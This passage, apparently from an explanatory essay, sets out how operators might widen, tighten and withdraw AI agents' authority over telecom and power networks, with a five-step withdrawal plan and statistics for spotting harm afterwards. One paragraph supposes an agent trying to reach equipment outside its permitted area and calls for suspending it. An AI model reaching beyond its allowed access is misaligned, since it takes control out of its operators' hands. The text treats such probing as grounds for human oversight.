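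The operator could relax the rule for one type of change at a time, such as tilting an antenna by no more than two degrees. Before doing so, it should see 3,000 drafts of that type of change without a harmful error, which would take 50 nights at 60 a night. It should also show that it can undo the changes within ten minutes over a separate connection, and that an alarm sounds if emergency calls start failing in any one area. The agent could then make that type of change by itself at 50 scattered sites, except during floods or other emergencies, which the trial wouldn't have covered.

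Other evidence should make the rule stricter. If the logs show engineers approving drafts within seconds, the operator should reduce the number of drafts. If the agent tries to reach equipment outside its permitted area, even once and unsuccessfully, the operator should suspend the agent until someone finds out why it tried.

### Withdrawing a system that is already running

Removing a system that people rely on is harder than refusing a new one. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited "growing dependency" as a risk.

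Suppose a utility has let an AI system locate faults and switch local power lines for three years. It could withdraw the system in five steps.

1. Find what depends on the system. The utility checks its inventory and network logs for every program that reads the AI's output, then blocks that output for an hour on a quiet day to see what else stops working. It might discover that text messages telling customers when their power will return use the AI's estimates.
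2. Rehearse working by hand. Every shift practises in a simulator, including a storm with dozens of faults. The utility should judge readiness by its slowest shift, since a storm could arrive during any of them. CISA also advises adding instructions for bypassing or replacing an AI system to emergency plans.
3. Run both in parallel. At first the AI stays in control, and staff write down what they would do before they see its choice. Then they swap. Staff take control, and the AI's output goes to a log they can't see.
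4. Remove the AI's authority. The utility cancels the system's account and closes the supplier's remote connection, then sends a harmless command from the old account to confirm that the equipment rejects it. It does this one district at a time, outside the storm season.
5. Watch error rates and restoration times for at least a year, and keep the AI ready to return.

If the system is doing harm now, the utility should switch it off first and take the other steps afterwards. Switching it off first is riskier because nobody will have rehearsed it.

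An operator may also lose a system without choosing to. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, aims to make developers throttle, suspend or shut down AI that could cause catastrophic damage. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes a security executive who warns that businesses relying on such a model could have their work disrupted overnight. An operator can also lose a system because its supplier goes bankrupt. It should therefore complete the first two steps even if it never intends to withdraw its AI.

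### How a harmful withdrawal would show

The utility should compare districts that have stopped using the AI with districts that still use it. Suppose restoration times rise from 60 to 80 minutes where staff have taken over, but a stormy winter also raises them from 60 to 75 minutes where the AI is still in use. The withdrawal then probably accounts for only about five of the extra 20 minutes.

The average restoration time can hide the worst effects. Suppose 5% of faults happen in storms, and removing the AI raises the restoration time for those faults from two hours to four. If other faults still take one hour, the overall average rises only from 63 to 69 minutes. The utility should therefore report restoration times for storms separately.

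Dangerous errors are rarer, so a change in their rate takes longer to detect. Suppose the utility had ten a year with the AI. If the rate stayed the same, chance would still produce 16 or more in about one year in 20, so 16 is a reasonable threshold for raising the alarm. If withdrawing the AI doubled the true rate to 20 a year, the utility would reach that threshold within a year about 84% of the time. An equally strict test after three months would detect the doubling only 38% of the time, so three months without an alarm would not be enough reason to dismantle the old system.

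Earlier signs may include rising overtime, alarms that sit unread for longer, and staff consulting chatbots on their phones because they can't keep up. If the log of what the AI would have done shows that the AI repeatedly located faults correctly while crews were searching the wrong section, the utility has good evidence that it is worse off without the tool, at least for finding faults.

Before withdrawing the AI, the utility should decide what result would justify bringing it back, so that nobody has to argue about it during a bad winter. If that result occurs, the utility could restore the AI's fault estimates as advice and leave the switching to staff.
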